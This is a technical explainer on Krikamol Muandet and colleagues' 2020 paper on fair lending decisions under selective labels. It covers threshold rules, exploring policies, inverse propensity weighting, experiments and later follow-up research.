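# Krikamol Muandet on algorithmic fairness and fair decisions with imperfect predictions

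## Lending decisions, missing outcomes and fairness before 2019

A bank that uses machine learning to decide on loans trains a model on its past loans, then uses the model to estimate how likely each new applicant is to repay. The bank cannot observe whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so the model learns from accepted applicants alone. Researchers call the recorded outcomes selective labels, because labels, the outcomes a model learns to predict, exist only for people who received a positive decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrated the difficulty with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases that defendant. The paper focused on evaluation. Because released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, their records alone are not enough to tell whether a model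 would have decided better than the judge.

The term is still in use. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, applies it to any case where the evaluation data come from the decision system one hopes to improve. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds a medical example, in which only the patients doctors chose to test have a final diagnosis.

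Missing outcomes also bear on algorithmic fairness, the field that studies how automated decisions treat different groups and how to prevent unjustified differences. A bank that has seldom lent to one group has little evidence about it, and its mistakes about that group can persist. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues (2020) argued that a decision maker in this position should learn a decision rule directly rather than treat the problem as prediction. Krikamol Muandet was one of the paper's five authors.

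Muandet works on kernel methods, which compare data points using a mathematical measure of similarity, and on causal inference, which aims to tell causes from correlations. He wrote his doctorate on kernel methods under Bernhard Schölkopf, lectured in mathematics at Mahidol University in Thailand in 2016 and 2017, and led a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen from 2018 to 2022. He then joined the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany as tenure-track faculty. CISPA now lists him as tenured since 2026, though an older CISPA page still shows the earlier title. According to CISPA, his group there also studies how to regulate machine learning, using game theory and social choice theory, which examines how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. His later fairness papers draw on both the causal and the economic parts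 of this work.

The lending paper dates from Muandet's Tübingen years. Its first author is Niki Kilbertus, then a doctoral student at Tübingen and Cambridge, followed by Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, Schölkopf, Muandet and Isabel Valera. They posted a first version in February 2019 under an earlier title, *Improving Consequential Decision Making under Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019). That version considered a decision maker who wants only to maximise gain, and left fairness constraints to future work. They had added those constraints by August 2020, when the paper came out at AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics. The paper forms the basis of the chapter "Decisions versus predictions" in Kilbertus's Cambridge thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021).

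### Utility, cost and demographic parity

The five authors describe an applicant by features x, such as salary and credit history, a group z, such as gender, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. They let z take only the values 0 and 1, and concede that this simplification may fit real gender or race badly. The decision d is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. A policy π gives each applicant a probability of getting a loan, written π(D=1 | x, z). Capital letters denote the corresponding random variables, and P is their true distribution in the population.

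They score a policy by its utility, the decision maker's average gain per applicant. A loan that the borrower repays brings in 1 − c, a loan that ends in default brings in −c, and a refusal brings in nothing. Accepting an applicant who repays with probability p is therefore worth p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c on average, which simplifies to p − c. Averaged over all applicants, this gives

u(π) = E[ π(D=1 | X, Z) · (P(Y=1 | X, Z) − c) ].

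The cost c lies between 0 and 1, and accepting an applicant adds to the total only if their probability of success is above c. If c is 0.7, accepting an applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying adds 0.1 to the total, and accepting one with a 60 percent chance subtracts 0.1.

This measure comes from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017). They wrote it for pretrial detention and coded the decision the other way round, so d = 1 means that the court detains the defendant. In their version, y = 1 marks someone who would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the cost of a detention in units of crime prevented. They call the utility "immediate" because it leaves out the decisions' long-term effects. It also treats every crime as equally harmful and every detention as equally costly. The lending version has the same limits.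 It assumes that a default costs the bank the same whoever the borrower is, and it leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant.

Demographic parity, a fairness criterion, holds when two groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, so that a bank lends to the same share of its male and female applicants, whatever their repayment rates. Equalized odds instead requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and that people who would default do too. If women repay more often than men, the bank can accept a larger share of women under equalized odds but not under demographic parity. In the published version of their paper, the five authors trade demographic parity off against gain by subtracting the penalty (λ/2)(b₀ − b₁)² from the utility, where b₀ and b₁ are the two groups' acceptance rates and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

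### Why threshold rules looked sufficient

Suppose the bank knows every applicant's true probability of repayment, p. Each applicant contributes π(D=1 | x, z) times (p − c) to the utility, so the best policy is a deterministic threshold rule that accepts everyone with p of at least c and refuses everyone else.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the optimum keeps this form under several fairness constraints, including demographic parity (which they call "statistical parity"). Only the cut-off changes, and it may differ between groups. Demographic parity requires a common acceptance rate, and at any given rate the decision maker does best to accept the most promising applicants within each group. If the groups' repayment probabilities have different distributions, equal rates generally require unequal cut-offs. For two groups of equal size, the best cut-offs are equally far above and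 below c. With c at 0.7, the bank might accept applicants above 0.65 in one group and above 0.75 in the other, giving up some profit in both groups. The proof assumes that the probabilities spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 without concentrating at single values, so that a cut-off can produce any acceptance rate exactly.

In data from Broward County, Florida, they found that such constraints could substantially reduce public safety. Their theorem also encouraged a division of labour, because if the best decision is always a cut-off on the true probability, a researcher can concentrate on estimating that probability and leave the choice of cut-off to someone else.

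A real bank has only an estimate, Q(Y=1 | x, z), which differs from the true probability. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that threshold rules built on even slightly imperfect predictions can be far from optimal, citing *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017). That earlier result concerns one specific method, which trains a predictor without considering fairness and then corrects its output to satisfy equalized odds.

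In a lending version of the counterexample, half of a population repays. Group membership matches the outcome for 95 percent of people, and one other feature matches it for 90 percent. A yes-or-no predictor built only to minimize errors will use group membership and ignore the other feature. The correction step then receives only the group, which it cannot use without violating equalized odds, so it has to treat everyone alike and is right half the time. A predictor that used the other feature from the start would have satisfied equalized odds and been right 90 percent of the time.

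Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge that graded probabilities from an unrestricted, perfectly trained model would avoid this problem. But they show that the problem returns when the model can use only a few features, and they add that in general nobody can learn the perfect model from a finite sample. The result is therefore a serious objection to correcting a model for fairness after training.

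It gives weaker support to the general warning about threshold rules. Without a fairness constraint, a threshold rule errs only on applicants whose true and estimated probabilities fall on opposite sides of c. The loss on each is the distance from the true probability to c, which cannot exceed the error in the estimate. If a bank sets c at 0.7 and estimates 0.69 for an applicant whose true probability is 0.72, it rejects the applicant and forgoes 0.02. For a lender who cares only about profit, small errors everywhere do little harm. The damage comes from large errors in some part of the population, which selective labels can produce.

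### The case for separating prediction from decision

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Algorithmic Fairness* that "a preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator." They argued that a university or bank that cares about equity should train the most accurate predictor it can, with group membership among the inputs, and address equity when it uses the predictions, for example by setting different cut-offs for different groups. In their college admissions example, including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency. Hiding race from the algorithm, the usual remedy, may therefore hurt the people it is meant to protect.

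Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) gave the principle a formal basis in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. They imagine a social planner who has a limited number of places and values outcomes in a disadvantaged group more highly. The planner multiplies each applicant's expected outcome by a weight for the applicant's group, ranks everyone by the product and admits from the top until the places run out. This is equivalent to using a single prediction model with a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group. The weights change the cut-offs but not the predictions, a result they call equity irrelevance.

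Constraining how a model is trained would only discard information, even when the records are biased. An employer may know that performance reviews understate one group's work, but would still want to learn from them as long as they carry some information about productivity. The employer predicts the reviews as accurately as possible, then adjusts for the bias using prior beliefs about how reviews relate to real work.

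Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues also address selective labels in a companion article, *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). They consider judges who discriminate against Black defendants by releasing only those who look especially safe. The Black defendants in the release data are then lower-risk than the white ones, so the judges' discrimination can lead an algorithm trained on those data to rate Black defendants more favourably. The argument holds only if judges act on something the data omit, such as a defendant's manner in court.

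This is a strong position, and it is hard to fault when the data are fixed and representative. However, the formal result assumes that the planner's training set is drawn at random from the whole population. Rambachan and colleagues illustrate the result with a lending example that does not meet this condition, because its data are past and current loans, which cover only people a lender had already accepted.

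Kilbertus and colleagues aim their reply at this point. Once decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, prediction and decision are no longer separate stages, since the cut-off that a bank applies this year selects the data from which it will learn next year. To make this exact, they write π₀ for the policy that was in force when the bank collected its data. The labelled cases then follow what they call the induced distribution:

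P_π₀(X, Z, Y) ∝ P(Y | X, Z) · π₀(D=1 | X, Z) · P(X, Z).

The first factor is how often a given kind of applicant repays, the second is how often the old policy accepted that kind, and the third is how common that kind is. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the product must still be rescaled to make the probabilities sum to one.

If a population is half salaried and half self-employed, and a bank has accepted 90 percent of the salaried applicants and 10 percent of the self-employed, nine in ten of its labelled cases are salaried. The repayment rate within each group is still correct, because the old policy changed only each group's share of the data. With enough loans, and a model flexible enough to treat the groups separately, the bank could still estimate both rates well. A simpler model that has to fit everyone at once will fit the salaried applicants and may misjudge the self-employed.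 The usual guarantees of supervised learning do not apply here, since they assume that the training data and future applicants come from the same distribution. The five authors offer this as a reason why prediction errors are often larger for minorities.

The formula itself assumes that the old policy depends only on x and z, which the bank has on file. If loan officers also relied on impressions they never wrote down, accepted applicants would differ from refused applicants with identical files, and the first factor would be wrong too. The 2020 paper leaves out this harder case, but Lakkaraju and colleagues built their evaluation method for it, and the companion article's argument about biased judges depends on it.

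Even under the easier assumption, the formula cannot correct for a kind of applicant whom the old policy always refused. If the bank had accepted no self-employed applicants, the middle factor would be zero for them and the data would contain no self-employed borrowers. A deterministic threshold rule creates the same gap for everyone below its cut-off, and further lending under that rule never adds outcomes for them.

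## The 2020 argument: why fixed cut-offs get stuck and randomised rules do not

Suppose a bank with a cost c of 0.7 has 1,000 applicants, divided into two bands based on their files. Band A has 600 applicants, 90 percent of whom would repay, and band B has 400, 75 percent of whom would repay. Both rates exceed c, so both bands are worth accepting, but the bank cautiously lends only to band A at first. It earns 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.12 per applicant. Lending to band B as well would add 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.7) = 0.02.

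The caution affects two groups of 500 people each unequally. Group 0 has 400 members in band A and 100 in band B, while group 1 has 200 in band A and 300 in band B.

| Policy | Utility | Group 0 accepted | Group 1 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A, reject B | 0.12 | 80% | 40% |
| Accept A, accept B with probability 0.1 | 0.122 | 82% | 46% |
| Accept everyone | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |

Lending to everyone is both more profitable and more equal. The bank cannot see this, because it has never lent to anyone in band B.

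### How a fixed cut-off gets stuck

Kilbertus and colleagues use the name "learning to predict" for the usual approach, in which the bank fits a predictor to whatever labels it has and accepts everyone whose estimate reaches c. Their Proposition 1 concerns a single round of this. Let V be a set of applicants who make up a positive share of the population, and suppose that

P(Y=1 | V) ≥ c but P_π₀(Y=1 | V) < c,

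so that V is worth accepting in truth but not in the data collected under the old policy π₀. Then at least one of the predictors that do best on those data, Q₀*, leads to a worse threshold rule than the best predictor Q* does:

v_P(π_Q₀*) < v_P(π_Q*),

where v is the utility minus the fairness penalty. The proof reads the condition on V as meaning that the old policy accepted nobody in V, as with band B. No loan in the data tests a predictor's estimate for band B, so a predictor that puts band B at 75 percent ties with one that puts it at zero. The second predictor would have the bank reject band B forever, and further loans to band A would not break the tie.

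The proposition therefore shows only that at least one of the best-fitting predictors is bad. Which of the tied predictors the bank ends up with depends on how its model extrapolates. The authors also claim that it does not matter how low the bank sets its first cut-off, since any cut-off hides some applicants' outcomes. This claim is too strong, because if the first cut-off is below the best one, nobody it rejects is worth accepting and the condition fails. The bank could not confirm this from its own records, however.

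Proposition 2 deals with a bank that retrains again and again. Write W₀(π) for the set of applicants whom policy π rejects. An update from π to a new policy π′ is "non-exploring" if it accepts nobody whom π rejected, that is, if W₀(π) ⊆ W₀(π′). (The paper prints this inclusion the other way round, but its wording and its result both need this direction.) Suppose that the first policy rejects everyone the best policy π* rejects, and some others too. Suppose also that the update in round t is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δ_t. Then

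Pr[π_T ≠ π*] ≥ 1 − (δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_T).

The paper states the bound with a strict ">", which cannot hold when every δ_t is zero. The bound holds otherwise because the bank must accept a kind of applicant it used to reject in order to reach π*, and the chance that it ever does so is at most the sum of the δs. If each δ_t is 0.01, the bank still has at least a 90 percent chance of being wrong at round 9. By round 99 this lower bound has dropped to zero.

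The argument then depends on whether real learning algorithms are non-exploring. Kilbertus and colleagues point to "error based" algorithms, which change their decisions only after a mistake on the training data, and give gradient boosted trees as an example. Boosted trees match this description only loosely, because in their usual form they fit probabilities and keep adjusting them even after no classification errors remain.

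Corollary 3 applies the bound to a policy that makes no errors but is not optimal. An error-based algorithm then has nothing to correct, so every δ_t is zero and the bank never reaches π*. The final version of the paper measures errors over the whole population. Without a fairness constraint, no policy can then meet both conditions, because a policy that accepts exactly the people who repay is already optimal. An earlier draft measures errors only among accepted applicants, which gives the sensible condition that everyone who gets a loan repays it.

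The corollary covers lenders so strict that they almost never see a default. The two-band bank does not meet that condition, because its 600 loans to band A produce about 60 defaults. Even if it made only ten such loans, there would be a 35 percent chance that all were repaid.

Extrapolation can also get a bank out of a bad lending policy. Suppose the bank ignores the bands and fits one repayment rate to everybody. It would estimate 90 percent for band B, start lending there, and arrive at the best policy by accident. If band B's true rate had been 60 percent, the bank would have lost money, but the defaults would have exposed the mistake. Errors about unseen applicants produce the data that correct them only when the errors are optimistic. This asymmetry seems to me the most durable part of the argument, and it does not need the propositions' stricter assumptions.

 

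The authors limit their conclusion to learning without fairness constraints, and such a constraint can itself move a cut-off that is stuck. A bank that penalises unequal acceptance rates can see the rates of 80 and 40 percent in its own applications. This gives it a reason to lower the cut-off for group 1, which would bring in borrowers from band B.

In a footnote to the thesis version, Kilbertus concedes that the criticism applies to simple point estimates, and that predictors with proper uncertainty estimates, or with a model of why data are missing, "may not be prone to the same issues." *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, takes this kind of approach. It combines the observed data with a label predictor and uses the predictor's confidence to derive conditions under which decisions are fair to the whole population.

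### Exploring policies and inverse propensity weighting

The 2020 paper's remedy is to give applicants in band B some chance of acceptance. An exploring policy has π(D=1 | x, z) > 0 for every kind of applicant that makes up a positive share of the population. Deciding every case by a fair coin would qualify, and the labelled cases would then have the same distribution as the population, but Kilbertus and colleagues call this unacceptable in practice. The chance of acceptance can be much smaller than one half, and accepting every n-th applicant, with no randomness, would also work.

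Suppose the bank accepts all of band A and each member of band B with probability 0.1. It makes about 40 loans in band B, and about 30 borrowers repay. Each of these loans stands in for ten applicants, so the bank counts it ten times. This is inverse propensity weighting: every accepted case counts as one over its chance of acceptance. To estimate the utility of a new policy π from data collected under π₀, the bank computes

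û(π) = (1/N) Σ π(D=1 | xᵢ, zᵢ) · (yᵢ − c) / π₀(D=1 | xᵢ, zᵢ),

where the sum runs over accepted applicants and N is the number of all applicants. For a policy that accepts everyone, band B contributes 10 × (30 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.7) / 1,000 = 0.02, which is its true value. Band A contributes 0.12 as before.

Dividing by N is essential to get the true utility. The paper defines the induced distribution only up to a constant, but treats the weighted average under it as equal to that utility. Averaging over the 640 accepted applicants, as the paper's gradient formula does, would give about 0.22 instead of 0.14. A bank that cares only about profit can tolerate this error, because it multiplies every policy's score by the same number.

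The mistake distorts estimates of fairness more. Under the accept-everyone policy, group 0's 410 loans have a total weight of 400 + 10 × 10 = 500, and group 1's 230 loans have a total weight of 200 + 30 × 10 = 500. Dividing by the 500 members of each group gives the correct acceptance rate, 100 percent for both. Dividing by each group's accepted members gives 122 and 217 percent, which makes an equal policy look very unequal. The bank needs weights for criteria that depend on repayment, but it can check demographic parity without them, because it has everyone's application and can compute how often a policy would accept each group.

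Proposition 4, the paper's positive result, shows that if π₀ is exploring, the best achievable value v(π*) is the least upper bound of the weighted objective over exploring policies. Exploring policies can therefore come arbitrarily close to the optimum, and the bank can score them all with data from π₀. The proof constructs a policy that accepts everyone π* accepts and accepts each remaining applicant with probability 1/n. If band B repaid at only 60 percent, the best policy would refuse it and earn 0.12. The constructed policy would earn 0.116 with n = 10 and 0.1196 with n = 100.

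This is true only on average, and a single round of lending can give a very different result. In the example, the estimate of band B's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.028, which is larger than the contribution itself (0.02). In roughly one round in four, the bank would conclude that band B loses money. It would have to pool about eight rounds to bring the standard deviation down to 0.01.

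The proposition also allows the bank to keep predicting, as long as it explores. The same 40 loans give an estimated repayment rate of 75 percent for band B, so an ordinary cut-off at 0.7 would then accept it. Kilbertus notes that data from an exploring policy allow an unbiased estimate of P(Y | x, z), which is all a threshold rule needs. Optimising the policy directly has a separate advantage when the model is too simple to fit everyone, because it concentrates on getting the decisions right.

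### How the algorithm learns

The paper's alternative, "learning to decide", adjusts the policy itself to maximise v, which is the utility minus a penalty of (λ/2)(b₀ − b₁)² for unequal acceptance rates. With λ = 1, rejecting band B gives v = 0.12 − 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.04, and accepting everyone gives v = 0.14.

The algorithm works in rounds. The bank applies its current policy to a batch of applicants and records the features, group and outcome of each person it accepts. It then goes through these records in small random samples. For each record it draws a hypothetical decision from the policy it is adjusting, which affects no real applicant. If the draw is an acceptance, the case adds

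(y − c) / π₀(D=1 | x, z) · ∇ log π_θ(D=1 | x, z)

to the update. Here π₀ is the policy that collected the data, θ stands for the new policy's adjustable parameters, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which changing them makes acceptance more likely. A repaid loan pushes the policy towards accepting similar people with a force of 0.3, and a default pushes it away with a force of 0.7. Among the 40 loans in band B, repayments push up by 9 and defaults push down by 7. The weight of ten turns the net push of 2 into 20, and the policy becomes more willing to lend to band B. After many such steps the bank deploys the new policy and starts collecting again.

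The fairness penalty also gives the bank an incentive to accept more applicants from band B. When band B has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, group 0's acceptance rate is 82 percent and group 1's is 46 percent. Raising that chance by one percentage point raises group 0's rate by 0.2 points and group 1's by 0.6, which narrows the gap. With λ = 1, this incentive is about seven times as strong as the one from profit. Both favour the same change here, but where the less accepted group is also unprofitable to lend to, λ determines how much profit the bank gives up.

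Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need a great deal of data if it starts from a poor policy, and that its estimates become noisy when the old policy rarely accepted people whom the new one favours. They therefore update the policy in stages, using either the latest round's data or the data from all rounds so far. They also suggest reducing the noise with established methods, such as capping the largest weights.

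Their basic policy is logistic. It computes a score from the applicant's features and converts it into a probability of acceptance with σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). A score of −2.2 gives a 10 percent chance and a score of 2.2 gives 90 percent. This probability is always strictly between 0 and 1, so every logistic policy explores.

### The causal assumptions

Weighting, like the induced distribution, assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome. If loan officers picked the 40 borrowers from band B on personal impressions instead of by lottery, and 38 repaid, the weighted estimate of band B's contribution would be 0.10, five times its true value. A bank that runs a real lottery by computer avoids this problem for new loans, but it cannot fix the records of officers' earlier decisions.

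When hidden factors shaped the records, differences between decision-makers can help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) assumes that, once the recorded features are taken into account, who handles a case is unrelated to the hidden factors and the outcome. If a lenient officer accepts 80 of 100 comparable applicants and 62 repay, then at least 62 percent of such applicants would repay, even if the other 20 would all have defaulted. If a strict officer accepts only 30 of 100 and 27 repay, the lower bound is only 27 percent. The paper proves that the most lenient decision-maker gives the best lower bound.

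The 2020 paper also assumes that decisions do not affect outcomes, so a loan reveals whether someone would repay but does not change how likely they are to do so. This is doubtful if the bank varies the size or interest rate of its loans, since a borrower may manage a small loan and default on a large one. The paper also keeps the population fixed from round to round and leaves feedback from decisions to later work.

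### The cost of exploring and the ethics of lotteries

The 2020 objective measures only the finished policy's performance, leaving out losses from exploration, which can be large. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, counted every decision, giving later ones less weight, in a simplified population whose members have no distinguishing features. The best policy in that setting was a threshold rule with no randomness. Its cut-off starts low and rises towards c as outcomes accumulate.

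Being lenient lets the lender gather information. A bank that thinks band B equally likely to repay at 75 or 60 percent expects 67.5 percent, just under its cost of 0.7. A short-sighted rule would refuse everyone in the band. A patient bank would lend for a while, because if the rate turned out to be 75 percent, it could expect to profit from every later applicant. If early borrowers default too often, Wei's policy stops lending for good, even though the true rate may be above c. Getting stuck can thus be a risk worth taking for a lender that discounts the future. Wei found that without discounting, the best policies always keep some chance of acceptance, like the exploring policies of 2020. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extended the analysis to applicants with a finite set of possible features.

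Random decisions also invite a moral objection. A logistic policy that gives band A a 90 percent chance turns away about 60 people whom the bank expects to repay. The bank loses 0.012 per applicant, and those 60 people can fairly object to being refused by chance when the bank could simply have accepted them. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that such refusals may seem wasteful to the bank and contestable to the applicant. They respond with the semi-logistic policy, which accepts everyone with a score of zero or more and applies the logistic probability only below zero, so some people whom a cut-off at zero would reject still get a loan.

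That answers the complaint about needless refusals, but it has a technical drawback. The gradient is zero for everyone with a score above zero, so their defaults do not directly affect the next update. If the bank wrongly accepts everyone in a band, only updates driven by other applicants can bring that band's score back below zero. The policy still treats people with identical files differently, since 40 members of band B get loans and 360 do not. Wei's deterministic rule avoids the lottery but creates what Wei calls "sequence unfairness", because people who apply early face easier terms than those who apply later.

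The authors do not extend their answer to criminal justice. Lending by lottery risks the bank's money and the borrower's credit record, but releasing people by lottery can endanger others who had no part in the decision. They leave such cases to a broader debate about the ethics of non-deterministic decisions.

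## Tests of the argument, from the 2020 experiments to 2026

Kilbertus and colleagues tested their argument on simulated loans, artificial data and criminal records. In the loan simulation, a new bank knows each applicant's FICO score, a widely used US credit score, but not the repayment rate for people with that score. It expects to profit if at least 70 percent of its borrowers repay, so c is 0.7. At first it lends to everyone whose score is above a cut-off between 500 and 800. It then fits a logistic model to the repayments and accepts everyone whose estimated chance of repaying exceeds 0.7. For each starting cut-off, the researchers sampled 10,000 scores from a population that was 80 percent white and 20 percent black, and evaluated the resulting rule on a million simulated applicants.

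Starting cut-offs of 650 or more led to nearly useless rules. Lenient starting cut-offs could lead to rules close to the optimum, with a smaller gap between the groups' acceptance rates than under the most profitable rule. Harsh starting cut-offs also produced demographic parity, but this doesn't show that the resulting rules were good, since a bank that refuses everyone satisfies it too.

The bank can misjudge low scorers even in this simple setting, where people with higher scores repay more often and the best rule is a cut-off on the score. It has to guess how people below its starting cut-off would repay from the behaviour of those above it, and a logistic curve fitted to high scores can be badly wrong lower down. The paper uses a large sample to show that more loans to high scorers would not help. The simulation covers one round of retraining and includes no randomised rule, so it shows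 the harm from a harsh start but not the benefit of a lottery. The good results from lenient starts also weaken the paper's claim that the height of the first cut-off does not matter.

### Exploring policies against threshold rules

The other experiments compared threshold rules with logistic and semi-logistic policies over 200 rounds, and the reported results are medians over 30 runs. In the artificial data, each applicant has a single score, which tends to be higher in one group than in the other, and the rules use the score but not group membership.

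In one setting the chance of success rises steadily with the score, and the best cut-off is at −0.3. The threshold rules fitted the upper part of the curve well but received no data from the lower part, and they did not reach the best cut-off. The exploring policies did. The parity gap was larger under the threshold rules than under the optimal rule, and about the same or smaller under the exploring policies.

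In the other setting, the chance of success rises above c, falls below it and rises above it again as the score increases, so the best rule would accept two separate ranges of scores. None of the competing rules can do this, because each has a single boundary. The exploring policies found the best single cut-off. The threshold rules settled near a score of 5 and missed the lower range, because they had no outcome data for anyone scoring below about 4. Higher utility came with a larger parity gap in this setting, so better exploration does not always narrow that gap.

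The news organisation ProPublica compiled the criminal records of people whom Broward County had screened in 2013 and 2014 with COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that US courts use, and recorded who was rearrested within two years. Kilbertus and colleagues set c to 0.6 and started every method from a model trained on 500 labelled cases. In each round they drew 4,096 people, with replacement, from 80 percent of the data. They kept the other 20 percent for evaluation.

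The threshold rule had a slight advantage at first. The authors also tracked the average gain over all decisions made so far, which includes any losses from exploring. On this measure, the exploring policies led after about round 100. They also had smaller parity gaps, even without a fairness penalty. A large enough penalty eliminated the gap but reduced utility.

The paper probably misdescribes these data. It defines y = 1 as a rearrest and d = 1 as a release. With c = 0.6, the utility formula would give the court 0.4 for releasing someone who is later rearrested and −0.6 for releasing someone who is not. The formula makes sense only if y = 1 means no rearrest. Two later papers that use COMPAS with the same formula code it that way, but the 2020 experiments may not have. If they coded a rearrest as 1, they would still compare two ways of learning from partial labels, but their utility figures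 would mean nothing for a court.

### What the 2020 experiments leave open

The COMPAS file probably suffers from selective labels itself, as the authors acknowledge, because someone who spends most of the two-year follow-up in jail has little opportunity to be rearrested. The experiment treats the file's labels as complete and correct, then hides some of them, so it tests the method in a simulation based on the file rather than under the actual conditions in Broward County. The problem is common. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* cites a 2024 audit that found selection bias in 85 percent of the benchmark datasets for fairness research.

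The test is also easier than real life. The 500 starting cases are a random sample, which a bank or court with a history of selective decisions does not have. The population never changes, and the same people come back many times over 200 rounds of 4,096 draws.

The baseline limits the comparison because it is a plain logistic model that ignores uncertainty about people it has never accepted. Unlike the baseline, the exploring policies give everyone some chance of acceptance and maximise utility directly. Testing a threshold rule with a small lottery for rejected applicants would have shown how much of the gain comes from exploration alone. Without that test, the results support exploring more clearly than they support "learning to decide" over "learning to predict".

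The exploring policies' lead after round 100 also depends on weighting every round equally, as the running average does. If the decision maker cared less about later rounds, the early losses would count for more, and these policies would catch up later or never.

Wei's model shows how much this matters. The lender updates a belief about the repayment rate after each loan, and each further applicant counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. Suppose c is 0.7 and the lender's belief is equivalent to having seen two repayments in three loans, an estimate of 67 percent. The next loan loses 0.033 on average. If the borrower repays, the estimate rises to 75 percent and each later loan is worth 0.05. If the borrower defaults, it falls to 50 percent and the lender stops. Making the first loan and continuing only if it is repaid breaks even when γ is 0.5 and is profitable when γ is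 higher. At γ = 0.99 this plan is worth about 3.3, roughly a hundred times the expected loss on the first loan.

The lender can stop too early, as under Wei's optimal policy, and here a single unlucky default can be enough. Only a decision maker who does not discount the future should always keep exploring, so the 2020 case for permanent exploration fits a public body that cares equally about all future applicants better than it fits a lender that discounts future profits.

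### Using the files of rejected applicants

The 2020 algorithm learns only from people it accepts, although the bank has everyone's application. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues argued in *Don't Throw It Away!* (2022) that ignoring the rejected applications makes the algorithm's policies unstable. The same applicant could get a different answer depending on the random numbers used to start training or the round in which they applied. Valera co-authored both papers.

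Their method, FairAll, uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each person's features into a short summary from which it can roughly reconstruct them. They design it to leave group membership out of the summary, and train it on both accepted and rejected applicants. Rejected applicants have no outcomes, but their utility is known to be zero, so their data can still be used. A policy then makes decisions from the summaries.

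A bank cannot learn from rejected applications whether those applicants would have repaid. If it has never lent to band B, it can learn from their files how many people are in the band and what they have in common, but not their repayment rate. FairAll therefore still explores and still uses inverse propensity weights for part of its training. The unlabelled files help it learn more from the few outcomes that exploration provides.

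Rateike and colleagues tested FairAll on artificial data, COMPAS, a credit dataset and a US healthcare dataset. A harsh initial policy labelled only 10 to 18 percent of the first round's cases. They repeated each 200-round run from 10 random starting points. On the artificial data, FairAll and a version of the 2020 method both approached the utility of the best fair policy, but the latter had larger and noisier parity gaps. It also became worse over time at giving people the same decision they would have received had their group been different. Rateike and colleagues report that FairAll was more stable, fairer and more profitable on the real data.

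The version of the 2020 algorithm used in the comparison minimises a weighted prediction error with a fairness penalty, whereas the original follows the gradient of utility. FairAll also makes the strong assumption that the quality the decision maker cares about, such as a student's potential, has the same distribution in every group. Differences between groups in recorded grades then reflect bias or noise, and a fair policy may lower measured utility without lowering true utility. This pattern appeared in the artificial data, which was constructed to satisfy the assumption. Researchers cannot confirm it with real data, because they do not observe the true quality.

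### When decisions change the population

In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Giovani Valdrighi, Valera and Marcos Medeiros Raimundo dropped the assumption of a fixed population. In their lending example, borrowers gain a point of credit score if they repay and lose one if they default, so lending decisions change the pool of future applicants. The decision maker tries to earn as much as possible while keeping the disparity between two groups within a set limit in every round.

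They leave out demographic parity because it needs no outcome labels. The 2020 experiments therefore tested fairness only by a criterion that selective labels do not obscure. The three criteria in the new paper all depend on outcomes:

- Equality of opportunity compares the shares of would-be successes that each group gets accepted.
- Accuracy parity compares how often decisions match outcomes.
- Qualification parity compares the success rates of the whole groups, including people the decision maker rejects.

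Measuring these criteria on accepted people alone fails, as the two-band bank shows. When it lends only to band A, it accepts 360 of the 435 people in group 0 who would repay, or 83 percent. In group 1 it accepts 180 of 405, or 44 percent, so the true gap in opportunity is 38 percentage points. Among accepted people, however, every borrower who would repay has been accepted, so both groups score 100 percent and the measured gap is zero. The paper proves that the measured gap in opportunity is zero under any policy. For the other two criteria, a measured gap of zero is possible but does not guarantee a true gap of zero.

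The alternative is to predict the missing outcomes and measure disparity on the completed data. For qualification parity, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo show that

observed disparity = true disparity + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is a group's rejection rate and ε is the average amount by which the predictions for its rejected members exceed the truth. For accuracy parity the last term has the opposite sign, and equality of opportunity has a more complicated version.

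Suppose the bank assumes that band B repays as often as band A, at 90 percent. The true rate is 75 percent, so ε is 0.15 in both groups. The bank rejects 20 percent of group 0 and 60 percent of group 1, so the error adds 3 points to group 0's apparent repayment rate and 9 points to group 1's. The true rates are 87 and 81 percent, but the bank sees 90 percent for both. The predictor is equally wrong about both groups, but it hides a 6-point gap because the bank relies on it three times as often for group 1.

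A decision maker can therefore keep the true disparity within a tolerance by keeping the observed disparity and the prediction term each within half that tolerance. The prediction term depends on people whose outcomes nobody sees, so the authors estimate it from previously accepted people, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected. This requires that everyone the current policy might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy, which is another form of the 2020 exploration condition.

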